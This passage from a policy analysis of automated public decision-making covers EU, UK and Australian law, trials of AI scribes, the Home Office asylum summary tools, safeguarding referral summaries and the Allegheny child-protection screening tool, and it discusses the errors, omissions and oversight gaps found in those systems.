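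Australia adopted a similar principle earlier, but only as advice. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, set out 27 principles in *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* (2004). One was that "expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion." The council accepted systems that help an officer exercise discretion, as long as they don't guide the officer towards a particular outcome. Many current tools would fail that condition, including any that displays "refuse" and a percentage next to the claimant's name.

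The principles had no legal force. Australian social security law allows the head of the department to use computer programs for any decision under it, including discretionary ones. The principles did not prevent Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt collection scheme. A royal commission on the scheme called for a legal framework in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. Parliament also revived the council, which had not operated since 2015.

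From 10 December 2026, the amended Privacy Act also requires federal agencies and larger businesses to describe in their privacy policies how they use programs in decisions that significantly affect people. The duty covers programs that make such a decision and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. A screening tool or a medical summary could fall into the second group, although it would have counted as mere assistance under the 2004 principles. But the duty is only to disclose, and a claimant is unlikely to read a privacy policy before filling in a form.

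### The EU test of material influence

The EU's AI Act relies more on how much a system affects the result than on discretion. It sets requirements for data quality, documentation, testing and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these uses include evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can use the exemption for a system that performs "a narrow procedural task" or "a preparatory task to an assessment", improves work a person has already completed, or looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing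 human review.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, and the legal definition explicitly includes evaluating their health. So a program that estimates the claimant's degree of disability can't use the exemption, even if a caseworker treats the estimate only as preparation.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this test. The paragraphs it adds to Article 6 cover only the safety components of products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main change for benefits offices is that the duties for these high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

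Providers that rely on the exemption must still list their system in a public EU database. The European Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but the legislators kept a shorter version (Fernández Hernández, 2025). According to Recital 22, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, registration is "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for relying on the exemption. Claimants will be able to find out that a vendor considers its screening tool preparatory, but only regulators can demand the vendor's explanation.

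The scope of the exemption depends on what counts as preparatory. The law firm Freshfields gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured information into structured data and sorting documents into set categories. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption strictly. If several linked modules together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, so a vendor cannot gain the exemption by dividing a screening tool into "procedural" parts. A preparatory function must be separable and must not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". The Commission gives the example of an application for essential public benefits. The European Partnership for Democracy (2026) expects the final version of the guidelines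 by the end of 2026.

Under this interpretation, a program that only sorts scanned post into medical and financial papers would probably be exempt. The screening tool and a medical summary that the caseworker relies on probably would not be. The payment calculator may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the calculator only carries out rules that people have written.

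Most of the sorting questions also appear in the Act's criteria for adding a new use to the high-risk list. The Commission must consider whether a person can override the system, how far people depend on the result, whether those people are in a weak position, and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed.

### When advice counts as the decision

The Dutch grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal formally made the decisions, but it is a legal question whether that is enough under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, the article would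 stop applying as soon as an official signed the result.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

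The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If Article 22 applied to neither the bank nor SCHUFA, the woman could not get an explanation from either, because the bank had made a decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed it hadn't decided anything.

The same reasoning could cover a benefits office that buys a "likely to qualify" score from a vendor. If its caseworkers nearly always follow the score, the vendor's score may legally count as the decision, whoever signs the letter. This could still be lawful, since a national law can authorise it, but the claimant would be entitled to safeguards.

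Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one legal commentator's criticism that the ruling may weaken protection. Whether a person took part in a decision is a fairly objective question, but it is harder to prove how strongly a score influenced her, especially for a claimant without access to the office's records. A 98% rate of agreement with the advice could mean that the advice is very good or that nobody reads the files. To tell which, an office needs to know what evidence the caseworkers opened and whether they depart from the advice when it is wrong.

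The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

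A caseworker who approves 60 refusals an hour from a screen showing a score and a summary spends one minute on each, which would be hard to call meaningful involvement. The case for calling it meaningful is much stronger if she reads the disputed evidence and can depart from the advice without asking permission. Her involvement must also be "in the taking of the decision". A reviewer who sees the file only after an appeal comes too late, so the Dutch student grant system under the 1986 law would probably count as solely automated.

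The 2025 Act generally made automated decisions easier. Organisations may now use them for most purposes if they inform people and let them make their case, contest the result and get a person to intervene. But the Act kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data, which a disability claim always contains. Without the claimant's explicit consent, a fully automated decision on the claim would need a basis in law or a contract, as well as a substantial public interest. The legal basis may already exist, because UK social security law has since 1998 allowed benefit decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

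Adding a person therefore has different effects under different laws. Under Article 22 and the UK Act, a decision no longer counts as automated if a caseworker really considers the claim. As the Commission reads the AI Act, her presence doesn't change the system's high-risk status, because the system still has the same purpose. At most, her presence can help show that the system's own task is minor.

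### Clerical steps that decide who gets heard

Some critics would say that the steps of a job can't be sorted into routine and judgement, because no step is purely routine. Clerical steps determine whose case reaches a decision-maker, and that can matter more than anything the decision-maker does.

There is good evidence for the second part. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. The eligibility rules stayed the same, but the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and the fall was largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Applications fell by only 10%, so the closures did not mainly deter people who would have been rejected anyway.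 The study concerns offices rather than software, but it measures how losing help with forms affects who receives benefits.

Discretion is also easy to overlook in clerical work. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, quote a 1969 definition of discretion that includes choosing not to act. By that definition, a clerk exercises discretion in deciding whether to phone about a missing page. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation rather than simply adding or removing it. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but the Dutch student grants fit this argument.

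Official descriptions of AI systems can hide the judgement involved in using them. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the Canadian government's public register of 409 AI systems. They found that 86% were for internal use, to make work more efficient, and that the entries left out most of the human discretion needed to run them. In their view, the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" instead of as decisions that people could contest. They studied only the entries, so the findings don't show that any of these tools harmed anyone, but they do show why an office should sort the steps of a job even when a system is labelled "internal" or "administrative".

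The question about which facts the decider sees applies even to steps labelled clerical, and this answers much of the objection. The completeness check is routine by the definition used here, but the procedure still doesn't let software close a claim, because the caseworker would then never see the case. The objection holds against anyone who assumes that a routine step is safe to automate, but the five questions don't depend on that assumption.

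One remaining difficulty is that almost every step affects which claims go forward. Even a date stamp can put a claim on the wrong side of a deadline, so a strict ban on automating such steps would rule out almost all automation. The office has to measure how much each step affects the outcome. It could take 200 claims that ended at the completeness check or the screening, contact the claimants, and decide the cases as if they had gone through. If 30 would have qualified, the error rate is 15%, and the office can compare it with the rate when clerks did the same work. The clerks' rate may have been higher, since they also lose letters and don't remind everyone.

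Another is help that staff gave without recording it. If nobody watched the clerk at work, the list of steps won't include her phone calls, so nobody will ask the questions about them. The office may not learn what she did until the software has replaced her.

The questions also apply only after a claim has arrived. They don't cover the design of the form, a decision to accept claims only online, or the closure of an office where someone helped people fill in the form. Sampling files would miss the people who stopped applying when the American offices closed, because they left no file.

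## Automating notes, summaries and searches

Many organisations start using AI to write up conversations, condense long files and find the policy that applies to a case. Whoever decides the case may rely on the result, as with the medical summary in the disability claim.

A widow might tell a social worker that she thought about ending her life when her husband died, years ago, and that she is now afraid of falling on the stairs. A draft record could leave out her fear of falling. It could invent a detail, such as that she lives alone. Or it could open with the suicidal thoughts and mention the stairs only in the last line, which would make the reader worry about the wrong thing even though every statement is true. If the draft also lacks references to the recording, the social worker may have to replay the whole conversation to find any of these errors.

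### AI scribes in clinics

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which she then corrects and signs. Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles tested two scribes in a randomised trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). For two months from November 2024, 238 doctors in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The figure for DAX Copilot was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

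The scribe saved little time in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes. These averages cover all notes, though doctors used Nabla in only about three visits in ten. If the whole gain came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds in each. Requiring doctors to use it for every visit might not triple the total saving, because they presumably used it where they expected it to help.

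Doctors with either scribe also reported feeling better. They scored nearly three points better than the control group on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions, and 32 to 40 points lower on a 400-point scale of task load. DAX Copilot improved these scores at least as much as Nabla did, despite saving no measurable time. Doctors may value not having to type while a patient talks. They also knew they had the new tool, and may have expected to feel better. Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm these results.

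The doctors reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and one mild adverse event occurred. Those ratings cover only the errors that doctors noticed, and a doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned a rash won't notice if the note omits it.

Afshar and colleagues ran a second trial with 66 clinicians, in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. In this stepped-wedge design, the waves started using the scribe at different times, so the researchers could compare clinicians who had it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* puts the time saved at 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of note quality, while UW Health's own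 announcement gives 30 minutes. Work exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, as Xi (2026) also reports in *ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*.

Less rigorous studies have reported larger benefits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care staff in a simulation spent 69% less time on notes, although visits were not significantly shorter. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but there was no control group. By contrast, RheumNow (2026) reports that in a study of clinicians at five American hospitals over more than two years, scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a 10%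 reduction.

Doctors' own estimates of how much time they save are particularly unreliable. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group in which most doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The records system showed that even the heaviest users spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes.

Clinics may also fill the time they save with more visits. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of several sites in which documentation time fell modestly while weekly visits rose modestly. The extra visits help patients on the waiting list, but the doctor's working day is no shorter.

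### Social workers' records

A social worker's record affects what happens next more than most clinic notes do, because other people use it to decide on care, often without meeting the client. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice service for social care. The charity CARE (2026) reports that the Institute found 85 councils were using AI transcription tools.

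The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. They said the tools saved time, helped them build relationships with clients and improved their work-life balance (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*). But the Institute warned of harmful inaccuracies in official documents, and CARE mentions records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. Interviews can reveal such errors but can't measure how often they happen.

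According to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers accept full responsibility for what AI tools write, but they differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what checking their output involves. One may compare the draft with her memory line by line, while a colleague skims it for names and dates. Both will sign the record, and a later reader can't tell how carefully it was checked.

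In a study of AI note-taking in social care, members of the public were fairly happy with a digital scribe if a human checked the output, but strongly disliked having no human involved, according to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes the study.

The British government published its first guidance on AI across children's and adult social care on 20 November 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced it with results from a pilot in Swindon, where writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours, down from 4, and the assessment conversation took 30 minutes, down from 1.5 hours. The department gives no sample size or comparison group.

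Social workers may well save more writing time than clinicians, because an assessment takes hours to write and a clinic note takes minutes. The shorter conversation is less clearly a benefit, because we don't know what was cut. It may have lost only the pauses in which the social worker used to write, but the widow might not mention the stairs until the fortieth minute. A shorter conversation also seems at odds with the announcement, which says that the purpose of saving time is to spend more of it with people.

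The department's list of uses also mixes different kinds of work. It includes transcribing and translating as well as "identifying gaps in support", which means judging what help a person needs but isn't getting.

### Writing as part of thinking

Writing a record makes a professional think about the case, so a professional who only edits an AI scribe's draft may think about it less, even when the draft is accurate. A speaker at an event held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, asked whether AI could coexist with social work that requires critical thinking.

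When the social worker writes her own note about the widow, she has to decide whether to call her "anxious" or "at risk of falling". While deciding, she may remember that the widow never went upstairs during the visit, and wonder where she sleeps. If she starts from a draft that says "anxious about the stairs", she will probably check only whether this is true and, since it is, move on.

However, much of a record doesn't require such thought. Typing out a client's medication and her daughter's phone number doesn't help a social worker understand her better. Social workers who write up their visits at nine in the evening may not think very clearly about any of them, and those who aren't taking notes during a visit can watch the client's face.

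The clinic trials don't settle the question, because they measured time, well-being and the errors that doctors noticed. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists long-term cognitive effects and the health effects of omissions among the topics that still need research. A direct test would have some social workers write their assessment before seeing the draft and others edit the draft, then count the risks each group missed.

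Until someone runs that test, an office can have the software draft the account of what people said and the social worker write what it means and what should happen. This keeps most of the time saving if most of the record is description. It saves less time where the analysis is the longest part, but the objection is also strongest there.

### The Home Office pilots

Asylum caseworkers in the UK decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution. Two main sources of evidence are the claimant's interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office's notes on conditions in the country they left. The Home Office has an AI tool for each. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript, and the Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising country notes.

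The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a summary tool and a search tool between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with the summary tool took 23 minutes (32%) less than a comparison group to review transcripts. Caseworkers with the search tool saved 37 minutes a case, 12 of them before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions.

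That conclusion is weak, mainly because specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers decide after specialists have removed the summaries most likely to mislead.

The samples were also too small to rule out a serious effect. The summary pilot covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and reviewers checked the decisions in only some of them. Even if they had checked every decision and found that 75% in each group met the standard, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 10 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore have spoiled one decision in twelve without producing a detectable difference in the results.

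The caseworkers logged their own times, so the 23 and 37 minutes may be as unreliable as the doctors' estimates. The Home Office also chose the offices based on their availability. The pilot's widely quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries is based on six of 26 survey responses. The 5% who doubted the search tool's accuracy were two people out of 39.

The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this was why the summaries saved them little time. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

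The Home Office warned that the pilots were small. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Most public information about how the tools have performed since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group published in October 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it based this report on ministers' answers to two MPs and on freedom of information requests. The report says both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long outperformed.

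Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Of these, 22% failed the first check, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second check failed it, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law network EIN. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first check, which leaves 19 summaries without a stated outcome.

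The second check cleared 26 summaries, leaving 30 confirmed failures out of 203, or 15%. It is fairer to compare the pilot's 9% with this figure than with 22%. The comparison is still rough, because the Home Office may not have chosen the 203 at random and the two checks used different standards.

The later standard was more lenient about omissions. The specialists score each summary on five criteria, including whether it leaves out the most important facts. But Illingworth found in a Home Office reply that a summary fails only if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores low for consistency. A summary could therefore omit the reason a claimant fled and still pass.

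Open Rights Group's estimate that 0.3% of summaries were checked is less certain. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so Open Rights Group divided the 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases handled in the four months. The tool may have produced far fewer summaries than that, since only about 62,000 cases were waiting for a first decision in September 2025. If it produced 20,000, the share checked would be 1%. Either way, nearly all summaries reach caseworkers without anyone reading them first, whereas specialists read every one in the pilot.

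The search tool gets even less scrutiny. According to EIN, a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped. The tool can lose important detail in its own way, because it condenses country notes that already condense reports from many sources. A note might say that police usually protect a minority in the capital but do not in the north. If the tool's answer keeps only the first half, a claimant from the north may lose her case.

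Asylum decisions have not sped up overall since the summary tool arrived, so the 23 minutes it saves have not produced a visible gain for claimants. Open Rights Group found that there were about 42% fewer first decisions per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the time between interview and decision was 29% longer. The tool may not be the cause, since staff turnover or a change in the mix of cases could have the same effect.

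### The argument over who decides

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), a legal opinion commissioned and published by Open Rights Group, three barristers argue that the tools differ from an index because they write new text. In doing so, the tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the caseworker has a legal duty to consider. If she relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, she may decide the claim unlawfully without knowing it.

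The barristers also think fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the summaries. A minister wrote in August that claimants are "not specifically told AI has been used". The barristers' opinion is an argument for one side, and a court might disagree with it.

The Home Office replies that caseworkers make the decisions. Its spokesperson told *WIRED* in October that AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A minister had told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). But caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript, as Alsherif and Deen point out in *AI in Asylum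 Decisions* (2026).

The barristers question how a summary can save a caseworker time if she reads the whole transcript anyway. They suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summary instead.

The two claims are compatible, however. The Home Office designed the tool partly to remind caseworkers of a case, and someone who already knows the outline can read the transcript faster. The 49 minutes that the pilot implies would give a caseworker about a minute for each page of a 50-page transcript, which is enough to read it. The pilot's average can't show whether most caseworkers read a little faster or a few stopped reading. The Home Office could find out from records of who opened the transcript and for how long.

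Working conditions make the barristers' suspicion more plausible. Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. He blames this partly on managers who set productivity targets but put much less emphasis on quality. He also found that recruitment was rushed and training was shortened. A new caseworker who is behind on her targets has a strong reason to read only the summary.

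The monthly quality check assesses whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but it doesn't cover the summary. A reviewer would have to compare the decision with the transcript to notice a fact missing from both the summary and the decision. Open Rights Group says the inspectorate has asked it for more information about the tools and may investigate them next year.

### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

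The Disclosure and Barring Service, another British agency, has avoided some of these faults. It keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. When an employer refers someone through the online portal, software now attaches a summary of the evidence to the case. Illingworth (2026) describes the tool in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, using the agency's entry in the public register of algorithms.

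About 16 caseworkers use the software for some 1,200 referrals a month, or about 75 each. They still have to review the evidence and decide whether a case goes further. Every point in the summary has a citation to the document it came from, and automatic checks test whether each statement follows from the passages the software retrieved.

None of this catches an omission. Suppose page 52 of an 80-page referral records an earlier complaint about the same teaching assistant. If the software never retrieves that page, every sentence in the summary can still be accurate and every citation can lead to the right page, so the automatic checks will find nothing wrong.

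An omission that favours the accused is also less likely to be discovered. Someone the agency intends to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so they can point out anything the summary omitted. But if a caseworker closes the referral because she never learned of the earlier complaint on page 52, nobody outside the agency is likely to tell her about it.

The agency identifies over-reliance as a risk and proposes training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and mandatory review of the source material. It tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted cases and then about 140 real ones, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. There is no evidence that the tool has caused a wrong decision, but nobody outside the agency could tell if it had.

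### Which summaries are routine

Omissions make a summary slow to check, as in the disability claim, so whether a summary counts as routine depends mostly on whether the reader already knows the source. A doctor who has just held a consultation can check the note of it in a minute or two.

| Use | Who could notice an omission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Note of a conversation, checked the same day by the professional who was there | The professional, from memory | Routine, apart from her assessment |
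| Reminder for a caseworker who held the interview herself | The caseworker, if she remembers it well | Routine while she still reads the transcript before deciding |
| Summary for someone who has not read the file | Nobody, without reading the file | Not routine; use it as a guide to the pages |
| Search that shows the original policy passages | A colleague who knows the policy | Routine if she reads the passages in context |
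| Written answer about policy without the passages | Nobody, without repeating the search | Not routine |

The same software can suit one caseworker and not another. The caseworker who interviewed an asylum claimant uses the summary as a reminder, but a second caseworker who takes over the claim after the interview first learns about the claimant from it.

A better model than GPT-4o would probably make up and leave out less, but its remaining errors would be just as hard to see. Caseworkers would also have less reason to look for them after a hundred good summaries.

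### Rules for designing a summary tool

Every sentence in a summary should link to the passage it came from. The pilot's designers saved some effort by leaving references out, but some caseworkers then lost the time the tool was supposed to save. Links make invented statements easy to find, because a sentence with no basis has no passage to link to. They also let readers check the emphasis by seeing a statement in context. The software can help with omissions too, by listing the pages that no sentence cites. In the safeguarding case, page 52 would be on a list of perhaps 30 pages, which a caseworker could skim in a few minutes.

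The office should also show the summary to the person it concerns, who is most likely to notice a missing fact. Asylum claimants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could send the summary with it. This would take some extra days and often require a translation. A claimant might also add to her story, but the office can keep her comments separate from the transcript and let the caseworker weigh them. In safeguarding, showing the summary to the accused person at the first stage could expose whoever made the report, so the agency would have to wait until it proposes to bar the accused person.

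Caseworkers need to keep using the full file, and telling them to read it is a weak way to ensure they do. The software can open the transcript beside the summary and require caseworkers to cite a transcript page for each reason for a refusal. A caseworker could still copy the page number from the summary's link without reading the transcript, so a reviewer should sometimes read the pages around the cited one.

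The time targets managers set matter as much as the design of the screen. If managers respond to a pilot like the Home Office's by allowing 23 fewer minutes per case, caseworkers who used to read everything will have to read less on any claim where the summary didn't help. Managers should first measure how long it takes to read the whole transcript with a summary beside it, and base the target on that.

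## Attempts to replace discretion with software

At the Home Office, a caseworker decides each asylum claim, at least formally. Other agencies have let software make decisions that call for judgement. Critics object that such software predicts the wrong thing, lacks relevant facts, can't handle unforeseen cases, makes value judgements for which nobody is accountable, and repeats each error across thousands of cases. Some of these objections would apply even to a model that never made a factual mistake.

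### Predicting a stand-in for harm

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate them all, so a worker decides which families an investigator will visit. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown the worker a score from 1 to 20.

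*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool calculates the score from two statistical models. One estimates the probability that the county will place the child outside the home after an investigation, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. Both use county records on earlier welfare contacts, benefits, criminal justice and mental health. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score that any child in the family gets on either model. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker must get a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

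County staff need to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records that, so developers train the model to predict placement and repeat calls instead. Recorded outcomes used as substitutes in this way are called proxy labels. Placement is also the agency's own decision, so if staff used to remove children from poor families more readily, the model will rate poor children as higher risk. Saxena and colleagues add that a client's situation may stabilise and worsen several times, which makes it hard to say which recorded outcome would count as success.

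Even a perfect prediction of placement wouldn't be enough to decide whom to investigate. Suppose one child has a 60% chance of placement whether or not anyone visits, because the family already gets all the available help. Another has a 20% chance, which a visit would cut to 5%. The score ranks the first child higher, even though a visit would do more for the second.

A proxy can still be good enough to help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American county, where teams of social workers could consult a placement score for some families but not others. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated no more families overall and the teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their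 attention to recent changes in families with long histories.

The trial is strong evidence for using such a score as advice, but it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score would have done better than the score alone, but that comparison relies on modelling rather than random assignment.

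### Missing facts and missing outcomes

A hotline worker may hear the caller hesitate, or a child crying in the background, but the Allegheny tool has only the county's databases. Records also tend to leave out how staff reached their decisions. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the monitoring system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. A model trained on such records can learn to reproduce the decisions without learning the reasons for them.

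Language models weaken this objection, because they can read the letters and notes that an older system would have reduced to tick boxes. If a claimant writes that she applied late because she was nursing her dying mother, the model can take that into account, compare her dates with the hospital's letter, and generate follow-up questions for her. It still can't use information that nobody has provided or written down, such as the state of her flat.

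Missing outcomes are harder to notice than missing facts. When judges decide whom to jail until trial, the court finds out how the released defendants behave but not what the jailed ones would have done. Suppose judges jail the young men who arrive in court drunk and release the sober ones. A model trained on the released men, with no data on drunkenness, will predict that young men are safe and recommend releasing the drunk ones too.

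Courts can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around this problem by comparing judges. In New York City, chance largely determines which judge gets a case, and some judges are more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release the court knows, and let the model choose ten of them to jail. They then compare the behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80.

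By the paper's estimate, using the model could reduce "crime", which here chiefly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing the number of Black and Hispanic defendants jailed.

These figures come from a simulation. In real courts that adopted risk scores, jailing fell much less than expected or not at all, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Judges varied widely in how far they followed the scores. Supporters of automation could conclude that judges waste a good tool, while opponents could reply that judges care about more than missed court dates. The method also needs many decision-makers who get similar cases by chance. A benefits office with one team has no more lenient team to compare it with, so it would have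 to approve some doubtful claims at random to learn how they turn out.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

A software fault at the Allegheny hotline made it possible to test whether people notice when a score leaves something out. For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the scores it should have displayed.

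Workers often sent an investigator when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they did so in almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and in about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and for 15% of the others. The workers had evidently found grounds for concern, although opening a case is also the agency's own judgement.

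Workers were not as good at catching scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly required an investigation, they still ordered one 57% of the time, compared with 66% across all cases where it required one. They needed a supervisor's approval to refuse, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

Conditions favoured the workers, who heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had been making these decisions for years before they had the tool. Someone who has only ever worked with a score might not do as well.

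Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to racial disparities at the same hotline. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
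|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap hardly changed. The simulation may also make the tool look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because in it the county investigates every child the tool rated high-risk. That is 58% of the children, which is more than the workers investigated. A stricter cut-off would have produced different rates for both groups.

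The corrected data reversed the finding on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers using it for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. They also point out that accuracy was measured against the tool's own proxy labels, which the workers were not trying to predict.

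### Cases nobody foresaw

An official who meets a new kind of case can stop and ask what the rule is for before she applies it. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argue that an algorithm can't do this. In their theory, as summarised in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm makes an illogical decision in such a case and can be corrected only with new data, after the person concerned has received the decision.

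At a Canadian child welfare agency, each family has a plan that lists activities, such as working with a mediator to settle custody. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used a language model to judge whether each of 6,031 case notes from 100 families showed work on the plan. A researcher labelled the same notes, consulting two colleagues from the agency when she was unsure.

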